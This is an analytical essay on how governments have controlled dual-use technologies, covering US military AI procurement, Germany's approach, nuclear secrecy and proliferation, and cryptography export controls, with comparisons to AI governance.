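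The Army's Future Combat Systems programme went much worse. It was supposed to produce teams of networked vehicles, both crewed and uncrewed. The Army treated Boeing, its main contractor, more like a partner than a supplier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2009 that this made oversight difficult, especially where the government had fewer skilled people than the company. The programme was restructured several times and then cancelled. By the mid-2010s there was concern that the government had too little control over powerful companies and could not turn their expertise into military capability.

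Future Combat Systems does not clearly show the dangers of soft regulation, though. Johansen and Kruck also cite a RAND evaluation that found planning mistakes and unrealistic requirements. If officials asked for technology that nobody could build, giving them more control over Boeing might not have helped.

By 2015 the United States was spending only 3.7 times as much as China. China then announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American officials warned of a new "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957. Johansen and Kruck argue that the Pentagon tried to build its own capacity because technological change slowed in these years while competition became strong. Its Third Offset Strategy was meant to preserve America's military lead through new technology, and most of the extra research money went to internal agencies. The Joint AI Center followed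 in 2018. The Navy set out to develop a combat drone in the UCLASS programme, but changed its requirements several times and ended up with a drone for refuelling other aircraft.

This time the main complaint was a lack of expertise. Private companies were better at attracting talent, some staff resisted change, and the new AI offices had unclear or limited mandates. The state had failed to replace private expertise and still struggled to buy it from anyone but traditional defence contractors.

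The spending ratio barely moved after 2015, but by the early 2020s American officials described China as an immediate threat to security at home. AI was also advancing fast, and the number of AI patents rose by 62.7 percent between 2021 and 2022. Industry produced more than 70 percent of foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) in 2023. The government bought more from private developers and regulated them more heavily. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the armed forces buy commercial technology, got a larger budget and new authority to award contracts. Its Blue UAS programme drew up a list of vetted drones and components. The government also barred its agencies from buying drones made in "adversary" countries and banned exports of AI chips to China.

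American chip producers complained that the ban would put them at a disadvantage. Johansen and Kruck say it is too early to tell whether hard regulation will last, but they doubt it will. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic is the sort of friction they would expect.

### Did technology slow down in the late 2010s?

The third phase is critical for the theory because it is the only one that fills the top right-hand cell of the table. If technology was in fact changing fast during that phase, the theory predicts hard regulation, which the Pentagon did not adopt.

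Johansen and Kruck say that computing power in AI kept growing in line with Moore's law, the observation that the power of a chip doubles about every two years. They date a much faster pace, with computing power doubling every 3.4 months, to the early 2020s. That is more than elevenfold growth a year, compared with about 40 percent under Moore's law. But the source they cite for the faster pace, Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), reports that the most demanding models followed it from 2012 to 2018, and that it continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3 in 2020. By January 2022, Lohn and Musser thought a slowdown might already have begun.

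*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) has lower estimates, but they still contradict the claim that the late 2010s were slow. It finds that computing power doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022. A separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015, starting at 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of the earlier trend and doubling every ten months.

The same dataset creates a problem for the second phase, since it shows computing power doubling every 18 months from 1952 to 2010. Johansen and Kruck cite a doubling every 18 to 24 months as a sign that technology accelerated in the 2000s, but that was no faster than in earlier decades. They also treat roughly the same pace as a sign of moderate change a decade later.

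The patent evidence is also doubtful. Johansen and Kruck report a plateau for most of the third phase and a drop around 2016. They cite the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), which describes AI patents as "steadily increasing" over two decades, from 21,806 in 2000 to 101,876 in 2019. A brief dip would fit that description, but a long plateau is harder to reconcile with it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted ten times as many published AI patent applications in 2019 as in 2013. That count may exaggerate real invention, because patent offices had yet to examine most of the applications, but a tenfold rise is still hard to call moderate.

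Johansen and Kruck include perceptions in their method, and could fairly reply that officials act on what they believe, whatever the doubling times are. But officials who compared AI to Sputnik probably did not think it was slowing down.

Which mode prevailed is also open to dispute. Johansen and Kruck argue that soft regulation gave way to centralisation in the mid-2010s, but their evidence for soft regulation includes the Defense Innovation Unit (2015), the Defense Innovation Board (2016) and Google's AI Principles (2018). They place the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in the centralising phase, although it dates from 2012. They acknowledge that modes can overlap and say that they identify the prevailing one, but with this much overlap, another researcher could reasonably call the late 2010s a mixture.

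The part of the theory about competition has better support. American policy relied mainly on persuasion while officials saw China as a moderate concern, and moved towards command once they saw it as a serious rival. There is much less support for the claim that the speed of technological change determines the choice between capacity and rules.

### Three rival explanations

Johansen and Kruck consider whether the reforms happened simply because the field is young, since new institutions have few entrenched interests to defend them and are easy to change. They accept this but argue that it doesn't explain why the reforms followed dissatisfaction and went in contradictory directions.

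They are only partly right. Any large programme produces complaints, so dissatisfaction supports their theory only if people complained about the side of the trade-off that the current mode neglected. In the second phase they complained about weak oversight, and in the third about weak expertise, as the theory predicts. The first phase is weaker evidence, because the Strategic Computing Initiative and LOCAAS fell short of their technical aims, and a government learning by trial and error would have moved on from them too.

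The case against party politics as an explanation is stronger. The market-friendly approach of George W. Bush's administration continued through Barack Obama's first term. Centralisation began in Obama's second term and peaked under Donald Trump, although Republicans might have been expected to prefer the market. Party ideology doesn't predict this sequence. Individual leaders may still have mattered, since a new defence secretary can change policy without a change of party, and comparing presidents would not show that.

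A third possibility is that companies lobbied for the rules, and that governments tighten control to protect domestic firms that are falling behind. Johansen and Kruck answer that American technology firms stayed at the front, and that the chip controls hurt American producers. They rely partly on patents to argue that Chinese competitors caught up somewhat in the last decade. But patents are a poor guide to who is ahead. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* shows China leading in patent grants while the United States produces more notable models.

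The chip controls are good evidence that the regulation was not simple protectionism, but the drone rules are not. Government agencies and businesses had widely used drones from the Chinese company DJI, and Johansen and Kruck concede that import restrictions directly benefited American producers. Drones are also much closer to autonomous weapons than chips are. Lobbying therefore remains a plausible explanation for part of the hard regulation in the subfield they chose to study.

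### What the study leaves unmeasured

Johansen and Kruck chose the United States because it has strong reasons to want both expertise and control. That makes it a good illustration of the theory but a less demanding test. They also have only four phases to compare, with two causes and four possible outcomes, so one doubtful phase matters a great deal.

Autonomous weapons may also be a special case. Armed forces are the main customers for finished weapons, so a government has more leverage over a weapons maker than over a company that sells a chatbot to the public. But the study's data on patents and computing power cover AI as a whole, and may not track progress in weapons.

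The study explains which controls the government chose, but it does not measure whether those controls delayed China's autonomous weapons or made American developers less inventive. Johansen and Kruck warn that tighter control could make start-ups more like traditional defence contractors and reduce companies' foreign sales. These are plausible ways for control to slow innovation, as its critics fear, but the study does not estimate the damage.

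### A comparison with Germany

*Innovation and Its Discontents* (Nelson, 2020) compares how the United States and Germany handle dual-use technologies, using AI and 3D printing as its main cases. During the Cold War, the Pentagon typically decided what technology it needed and paid to develop it. By 1960, defence research accounted for 80 percent of federal research and development funds. The Pentagon now increasingly buys finished commercial products, which is quicker but makes it harder to control where the technology goes.

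Accounts of the late 2010s differ. Johansen and Kruck describe the Third Offset Strategy mainly as an effort to build capacity inside the Pentagon. Nelson sees a turn towards private-sector innovation, and notes that the Joint AI Center worked with industry and universities. The strategy included both, which is another reason to doubt that one mode clearly prevailed.

Germany directs its research mainly towards industry. Its Fraunhofer Institutes, which are partly government-supported research centres, help small and medium-sized businesses innovate. Defence spending is unpopular across the political parties, and the 2018 national AI strategy, which planned to invest €3 billion, had very little to do with defence.

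Germany's experience suggests that military control isn't the main obstacle to AI innovation, since keeping the military at a distance didn't produce a strong AI industry there. Germany had only about 3 percent of the global AI market, while the United States was home to about 40 percent of the world's AI companies. Nelson points to a shortage of venture capital and large technology firms, and to strict privacy law. Germany did much better in fields such as lasers and sustainable energy, although Nelson relies heavily on a single *Harvard Business Review* article for that claim. German public spending on AI has since picked up. Stanford HAI counts $505 million in government AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, 40 percent of it in 2024.

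Germany also did little to stop technology from leaving. The Chinese company Midea took over Kuka, a German robotics firm, and gained access to sensitive technology. Germany sought to restrict foreign investment in dual-use technology only after the takeover. Its new rules allow officials to review a purchase when a non-EU investor's stake reaches 25 percent, or 10 percent in sensitive security fields. Nelson reports that universities and research institutes working on 3D printing operated outside export controls, so a visitor might pick up practical knowledge there that a manufacturer would have to protect.

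One of Nelson's headings reads "Innovation without Regulation leads to Proliferation". The German evidence makes that plausible, but it doesn't show that regulation would have kept the technology in Germany. The United States had vetted foreign takeovers since 1975, and it cleared the Kuka deal too.

Nelson attributes such failures partly to the separation between the officials who buy new technology and those who try to stop its spread. They work in different parts of government, and in both countries they tend to connect only after a crisis.

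## Historical case: nuclear technology

Nuclear technology has been under stricter state control than any other technology, and there are now eighty years of results. For a time the United States government owned the country's bomb factories, reactors and reactor fuel, and restricted almost all knowledge about them. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, these controls were stricter than any that Congress imposed on another subject before or since.

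### Secrecy during the war

Physicists themselves began the secrecy around fission research. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and within months many physicists realised that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, feared that Nazi Germany would build one and urged colleagues to stop publishing. His first attempts failed, but by June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing fission papers before journals could print them.

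Withholding one American paper may have made a real difference. The paper indicated that graphite would work very well for slowing down neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The American paper could have corrected their mistake. But a Soviet physicist noticed how little American journals were printing about the atomic nucleus and concluded from this that the United States had made the subject secret.

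The Army took over the bomb programme in June 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project. Its head, General Leslie Groves, insisted on "compartmentalisation", under which people received only the information they needed for their own task. Groves later explained that leading scientists who knew about the whole project would have been distracted by everything interesting in it.

Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that compartmentalisation, which civilian research managers had introduced before the Army arrived, had badly delayed the bomb. Without it, he said, the Americans would have realised in autumn 1940 that they could make enough light uranium for a weapon. Instead they learned this in mid-1941 from British scientists, who were not compartmentalised. Szilard thought the earlier start would probably have produced bombs before the invasion of Europe. His dates don't quite support that,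 since the first test took place in July 1945, and eight or nine months earlier would have been autumn 1944, a few months after the June landings. Still, eight or nine months would be a long delay for a project the Army completed in about three years.

The project nevertheless moved very fast and attracted many of the best physicists in the country. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason for both. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, said in 1950 that nobody could set up such a project, with the necessary secrecy, except in wartime.

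### The state monopoly and its end

After the war, some in Congress wanted to free the basic science and restrict only the engineering. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill took this approach, but the line between the two proved too hard to draw. In early 1946, news broke of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada. That April, a Senate committee added what Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013) calls a "draconian secrecy provision". A rival proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, would have relied on international control of nuclear materials rather than on secrecy.

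The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs) and using that material for power. Such data was "born classified", meaning that it was secret from the moment it existed, without any official's decision. The rule also applied to private citizens, so a physicist working alone could in principle discover something and lack the security clearance to possess it. In 1950 *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 printed copies of an issue because officials objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb.

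The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, control of the whole field. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the result as "a virtual Government monopoly" that ruled out private, commercial use of atomic energy.

Congress ended the monopoly in 1954, largely because officials feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power. Companies could now own reactors under licence and apply for access to secret data. The United States also began helping other countries to build reactors, relying on safeguards to keep those countries from making weapons. Quist points out that this meant accepting a risk that some of them would make weapons anyway.

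Later controls were international. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* puts the treaty's membership at 191 countries. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device that it had made with supposedly peaceful facilities. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales.

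### How far the bomb spread

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, only four years after the United States. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet one closely copied it. Compartmentalisation did little to stop Fuchs because he worked on the design himself.

The 1946 Act also cut off Britain and Canada, which had contributed to the wartime project. An encyclopedia entry on the *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the result as a "substantial rift" with Britain. The cut-off may have slowed Britain, but it went ahead alone and tested its own bomb in October 1952. The United States also lost a partner whose scientists had corrected American thinking in 1941.

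Nuclear weapons have spread much less than governments feared. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. There are nine today, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026). A tenth, South Africa, built six weapons and then dismantled them.

Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces in part. McNamara estimated how soon each country could test a bomb and how much it wanted one.

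| Country | Estimated years to a first test, from 1963 | Estimated motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built weapons |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | No weapon |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No weapon |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No weapon |
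| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No weapon |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | No weapon |

Motivation predicted which countries built nuclear weapons better than ability did. Canada could have tested a bomb almost at once and never did. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons but weren't on McNamara's list of likely candidates. Egypt is the table's best example of a country that lacked the means. It asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms, and both refused.

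### Denial or restraint?

The history of the gas centrifuge helps separate the effect of denying countries technology from the effect of their choosing not to build weapons. Natural uranium contains very little of the light form that a bomb needs, so a weapons programme has to "enrich" it. The early American method, gaseous diffusion, required enormous plants. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp's comparison, in which such a plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier form moves outwards. By the 1960s a few dozen people could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and produce enough uranium for one bomb a year.

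The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but dropped them, partly because they kept breaking down. After the war, Gernot Zippe, an Austrian held prisoner in the Soviet Union, helped to solve these problems. He left in 1956, continued his work in Germany and then repeated it in an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. American officials learned of Soviet advances because an expert had moved between countries, which a strict government tries to prevent.

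*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes a 1960 Union Carbide study, which estimated that a highly industrial country could be producing bomb material in about five years and a non-industrial one, with help, in about eight. Alarmed US officials persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that this would work but thought it "worth trying". Details of the talks leaked, and newspaper stories about them made the centrifuge better known around the world.

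The centrifuge designs stayed secret for about 15 years. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch company in the centrifuge programme, stole them and took them to Pakistan. His organisation bought the necessary equipment through secret networks and later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea.

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that Khan was hardly necessary. Kemp examined how about twenty countries developed centrifuges and concluded that nearly every state could build a basic machine without foreign help or controlled goods. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries succeeded with "a minimum of technical and human resources". Most countries that could enrich uranium never built a bomb. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp attributes this to good relations with the United States, the lack of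 a serious threat and a widespread belief that responsible countries don't have nuclear weapons.

This is strong evidence that denial isn't the main reason there are only nine nuclear states today. It is weaker evidence about the early decades, because Kemp thinks technology was a real barrier that gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Even after that, Pakistan went to great trouble to steal designs and smuggle parts, which suggests that developing everything at home would have been slower. Kemp also accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not organise a research programme well enough to succeed, and that technology controls make such weaknesses worse.

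*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* focuses more on supply. To build a bomb, a country needs both the desire and the technology. The paper takes the desire as given and examines how countries get the technology. Only two states built a bomb in the late Cold War. Between then and 2014, one more acquired nuclear weapons and another gave them up.

The two explanations also overlap. A government is more likely to decide against a bomb if building it would take fifteen years and cause trouble with its suppliers. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1985 that developing countries had weaker incentives to build than people had once thought, and that the disadvantages of trying had generally grown. Denial probably gave restraint time to develop, but it could not have kept the number of nuclear-armed states at nine if forty governments had badly wanted the bomb.

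### What control did to innovation

Limits on information most clearly harmed companies that wanted to use nuclear energy. The companies told Congress in 1953 that they could make progress only if it relaxed them. Walker and Wellock agree that the limits had "thwarted" commercial applications.

But by August 1955, after the limits were relaxed, only five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build nuclear plants. Reactors were expensive, nobody knew which design would work best, and executives worried about accidents. The monopoly probably delayed commercial nuclear power by less than the eight years it lasted, because much of the industry wasn't ready. Britain's progress, which worried American officials, also came from a government programme, so state ownership was evidently compatible with rapid development.

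Centrifuges are a more serious example of lost innovation. The United States initially led the field, according to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009), but Europe kept working on the technology after the Manhattan Project dropped it. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission allowed four American companies to do private centrifuge research, then asked them to stop, which they did. By late 1966 only 495 Americans were cleared to see centrifuge secrets, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. The centrifuge later became the standard way to enrich uranium. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp) reports that the last two diffusion plants were in the United States and France.

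Secrecy is a weak explanation for the slow American move from diffusion to centrifuges, because the German and Dutch centrifuge programmes were also secret from about 1961 and succeeded. France, where American secrecy law didn't apply, also had a diffusion plant. A country that has already paid for a huge diffusion plant has less reason to replace it. Stopping the four companies likely did more harm than secrecy itself, because it removed people who might have pushed for centrifuges despite that investment.

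The effect of classification on basic research is harder to judge. Congress seems to have decided that the 1946 rules were too strict. The 1946 law let officials release data only if this would not "adversely affect" national security. The 1954 law changed the test to "undue risk", and much more information came out as a result. Nobody can say which discoveries the stricter rule prevented, because physicists could not know what they had missed in secret papers they never read.

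### Whether AI has the features that made control work

Control of nuclear technology depended heavily on controlling fissile material. Every bomb needs fissile material, which is very hard to make, and a country that has used it in one bomb cannot use it in another. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. They are also hard to make, they come from a small number of companies, and training a frontier model requires a great many of them.

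The resemblance between chips and uranium ends once training is finished, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Chips are therefore more like enrichment plants than uranium, and model weights are like enriched uranium, except that anyone who has the weights can copy them.

The computing power needed for a given result in image recognition fell by half every nine months. The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb doesn't fall that quickly, but the method of producing it did change. Centrifuges let countries enrich uranium without the huge plants on which the early controls depended, and a training method that needs fewer chips could weaken chip controls in the same way.

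Large plants made nuclear programmes visible. A frontier data centre is also large and uses a lot of electricity, so satellites can find it, but their images do not show whether it is training a targeting system or answering customers' questions. An enrichment plant raises suspicion because few countries have a good commercial reason to build one, whereas companies build data centres all over the world. Small centrifuge plants can escape notice, and so can the facilities used to train smaller models.

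Nuclear technology and AI differ even more in their civilian markets. There was no nuclear power industry in 1946, so a government monopoly took little away from anyone. As late as 1957, participants in an American Management Association symposium expected no quick profits from the atomic industry for a decade. A similar monopoly on AI would deprive existing customers of products and owners of their businesses.

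States are also less likely to forgo AI than nuclear weapons. Canada and Sweden could forgo the bomb without being any less prosperous. Few governments will forgo AI, because they want it for hospitals, offices and factories, and much of what they acquire for those purposes is also useful to an army.

### The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

American officials still like to compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. A congressional commission called for a Manhattan-style AI programme in 2024, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Supporters see the original project as a precedent for combining government resources with scientific talent. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits scientists with the breakthroughs and the Army with building and guarding the places where they worked. The National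 Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues instead that the real lessons are talent and steady research funding, and that China is following them while America risks forgetting them.

The need for public funding would be a weaker reason for a state project now than it was in 1942. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of annual American output. That share of today's economy would be roughly $120 billion, less than half of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. Governments also had the early lead in nuclear weapons, while companies have it in AI. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, concludes that it is too late for governments to monopolise AI.

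In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze objects to the reassuring tone of the nuclear comparison. He argues that people choose historical analogies with reassuring endings, and that the nuclear arms race is one of them because the West is supposed to have won. Someone who remembers the Manhattan Project as a success may forget that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

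In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks the nuclear analogy is misdirecting AI policy and identifies three neglected parts of it: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. Gibbons finds the command-and-control comparison partly useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Both arrangements put too much responsibility on one person.

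The nuclear comparison is misleading about how AI causes harm. A nuclear launch kills people directly, whereas a released model does its damage later, when someone else uses it to plan a cyberattack, for example. No nuclear power has offered its weapons to the public, so we can learn little from nuclear history about when a dangerous product is safe to sell. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with these threats, which is hard to reconcile with a race. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, likewise argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks.

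Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the nuclear record is still useful, mainly because it shows that bitter enemies can agree on limits and check each other's compliance. They accept that AI differs from nuclear weapons in that companies lead its development, it is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

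Fujimoto and Benz's best example is a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. Both sides could accept its readings without trusting each other. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a model, but not well enough to convince a suspicious government that the model is harmless.

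For now, they favour confidence-building measures, such as openness about military AI research, over a treaty. They want AI researchers to take a leading role in inventing the missing verification tools. Physical inspection may be more promising than they suggest, at least for the largest models. They describe AI advances as happening in "small laboratories and computing clusters", but training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, which inspectors could count. However, inspectors could not tell from the count what a model can do or how many copies of it exist.

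## Historical case: cryptography, from the 1970s to December 2026

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption resembles AI more closely than nuclear technology does. Anyone can copy an encryption program at almost no cost, universities and companies invent most of the methods that the public uses, and armies need it as much as banks do. The United States nevertheless controlled strong encryption as a weapon until the late 1990s.

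The strength of an encryption product depends partly on the length of its key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values, which a group of ordinary computers could search in the 1990s. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many, far too many for any computer to try.

### The fight over publication

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition from academic researchers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at MIT invented RSA, a practical system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. British government mathematicians had found essentially the same methods by 1974.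 They kept them secret until 1997, but outside researchers had caught up within two to four years.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at an upcoming conference might break arms-export law. The NSA said Meyer had acted alone. Hellman went anyway and presented his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyer was less sure that the university could defend students than faculty.

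The next year, the government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on Carl Nicolai, who had designed a voice scrambler with friends in Seattle. Both complained publicly, and officials withdrew the orders within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, turned to negotiating. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented.

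Voluntary review most influenced organisations that needed the government's business. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, on new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer had already given a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

An earlier request worked much better. In 1974 IBM researchers designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for American government and business, discovered a powerful way to attack many ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM strengthened its cipher against the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method quiet. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently rediscovered it and published it in about 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. Sixteen years is a long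 delay for an idea that fits in a single paper. Only a few people knew the secret, and IBM could sell its cipher without revealing it.

### Encryption as a munition

The US Munitions List, the official list of weapons that need an export licence, included strong encryption software. The State Department issued the licences with advice from the NSA, and multilateral export-control bodies coordinated similar rules among allies. Licensing was manageable when the customer was a known bank, but a company that sold software to the general public could not say who would use it.

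In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market products for export quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit one to most of the world. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, cracked a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

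At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved most encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's less strict export rules. It also offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, showed that 56-bit encryption was weak by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

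### Printed code and the courts

The export rules restricted software on a disk but not the same code printed in a book. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Copies soon appeared abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally mail to Europe. When a new version came out in 1997, more than 70 volunteers across Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning the printed pages and correcting errors in the scans.

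Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about a popular textbook, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*. Officials replied that the book could be exported but a floppy disk containing its code could not. Karn sued and lost in the district court.

Daniel Bernstein, who had wanted to publish a cipher as a graduate student at Berkeley, won in a federal appeals court in May 1999. The court ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. It later withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules first.

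Congress added to the pressure from the lawsuits, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives were sponsoring a bill to relax the controls. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to sell mass-market encryption with keys of any length to almost every country, after a single technical review.

### How long foreign users waited

Foreigners willing to install PGP had strong email encryption in 1991, almost as soon as Americans did. Those who used the browser that came with their computer might have waited about five years for strong encryption, from the first encrypted browsers in the mid-1990s until 2000.

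Foreign programmers shortened the wait for strong encryption outside the United States. In 1995 two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, began releasing SSLeay, a free library of strong web encryption. It became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the web later used. A German company, Brokat, sold banks an add-on that gave customers 128-bit encryption in a 40-bit browser. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of those products used strong algorithms. One of the survey's authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. The survey counted products rather than sales, so it doesn't show how many people used them.

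The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. That seems right, and the delay probably helped the NSA a lot. An agency that collects foreign communications in bulk can read more of them when most people have weak encryption, even if a careful spy or terrorist has PGP. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much useful information the NSA gained from the delay.

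### What the controls cost

Estimates of lost sales varied widely. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobby group of computer manufacturers that wanted the rules relaxed, forecast that the controls could cost American companies up to $60 billion a year by 2000. The group assumed that customers would reject whole computer systems because of weak encryption. The National Research Council put the minimum loss at a few hundred million dollars a year. The NSA had no reason to exaggerate the damage, but its joint study with the Commerce Department reported that buyers in many countries found exportable American encryption unsatisfactory.

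The controls also reduced security at home. Maintaining two versions of a product was expensive, so some companies sold the weak one to everybody. Americans could not fully take part in some free software projects that were building strong encryption. Gilmore, an American, founded FreeS/WAN, which encrypted internet traffic for the Linux operating system, but the project refused code from Americans so that US export law would not apply to it.

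The US government never managed to impose licensing on academic cryptography, and the field flourished. The United States remained one of its main centres, although in 2000 the government chose a design by two Belgians for its new standard cipher, AES.

Some of the damage appeared much later, because many web servers still supported export-grade encryption long after the law had stopped requiring it. In 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, in which someone between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request a weak export key. The server supplied one, and a bug led many browsers to accept it. The attacker could then crack the key for about $100 of rented computing and read the traffic. The NSA's website was vulnerable. A related attack in 2016, DROWN, exploited 40-bit export encryption, and researchers estimated that a third of HTTPS servers were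 vulnerable to it.

### Do controls on software always fail?

Controls on cryptography failed against published methods, and people often cite this history to show that controls on software are futile. Once Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA had explained their work, a competent programmer in Brisbane could write a product as good as an American one, but US law could stop only Americans.

But IBM's secret lasted 16 years, and browsers with weak encryption remained common abroad for about five. Very few people knew the secret, and most browser users did not look for the better software that was available. Control of AI may work in similar circumstances. A company can keep a training method secret for a while, and a weak default model may hold back casual criminals, but neither would do much against a determined state.

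The NSA also wanted encryption controls to keep foreigners' defences weak so that it could read their messages, a purpose most AI controls lack. A government that restricts an AI model because it can break into computers is trying to deny foreigners a means of attack, which is easier to justify to the public. But the same model can help a foreign hospital repair its software, so restricting it may still leave foreign defences weaker.

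### The reported request to pause research

AI has revived the old argument about cryptography research. In July 2026 Anthropic openly published two attacks its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, one significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks. The world was already moving to "post-quantum" encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers, and attacks on the new methods would show which ones to trust.

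The companies kept their next discoveries secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other government bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the cryptography.

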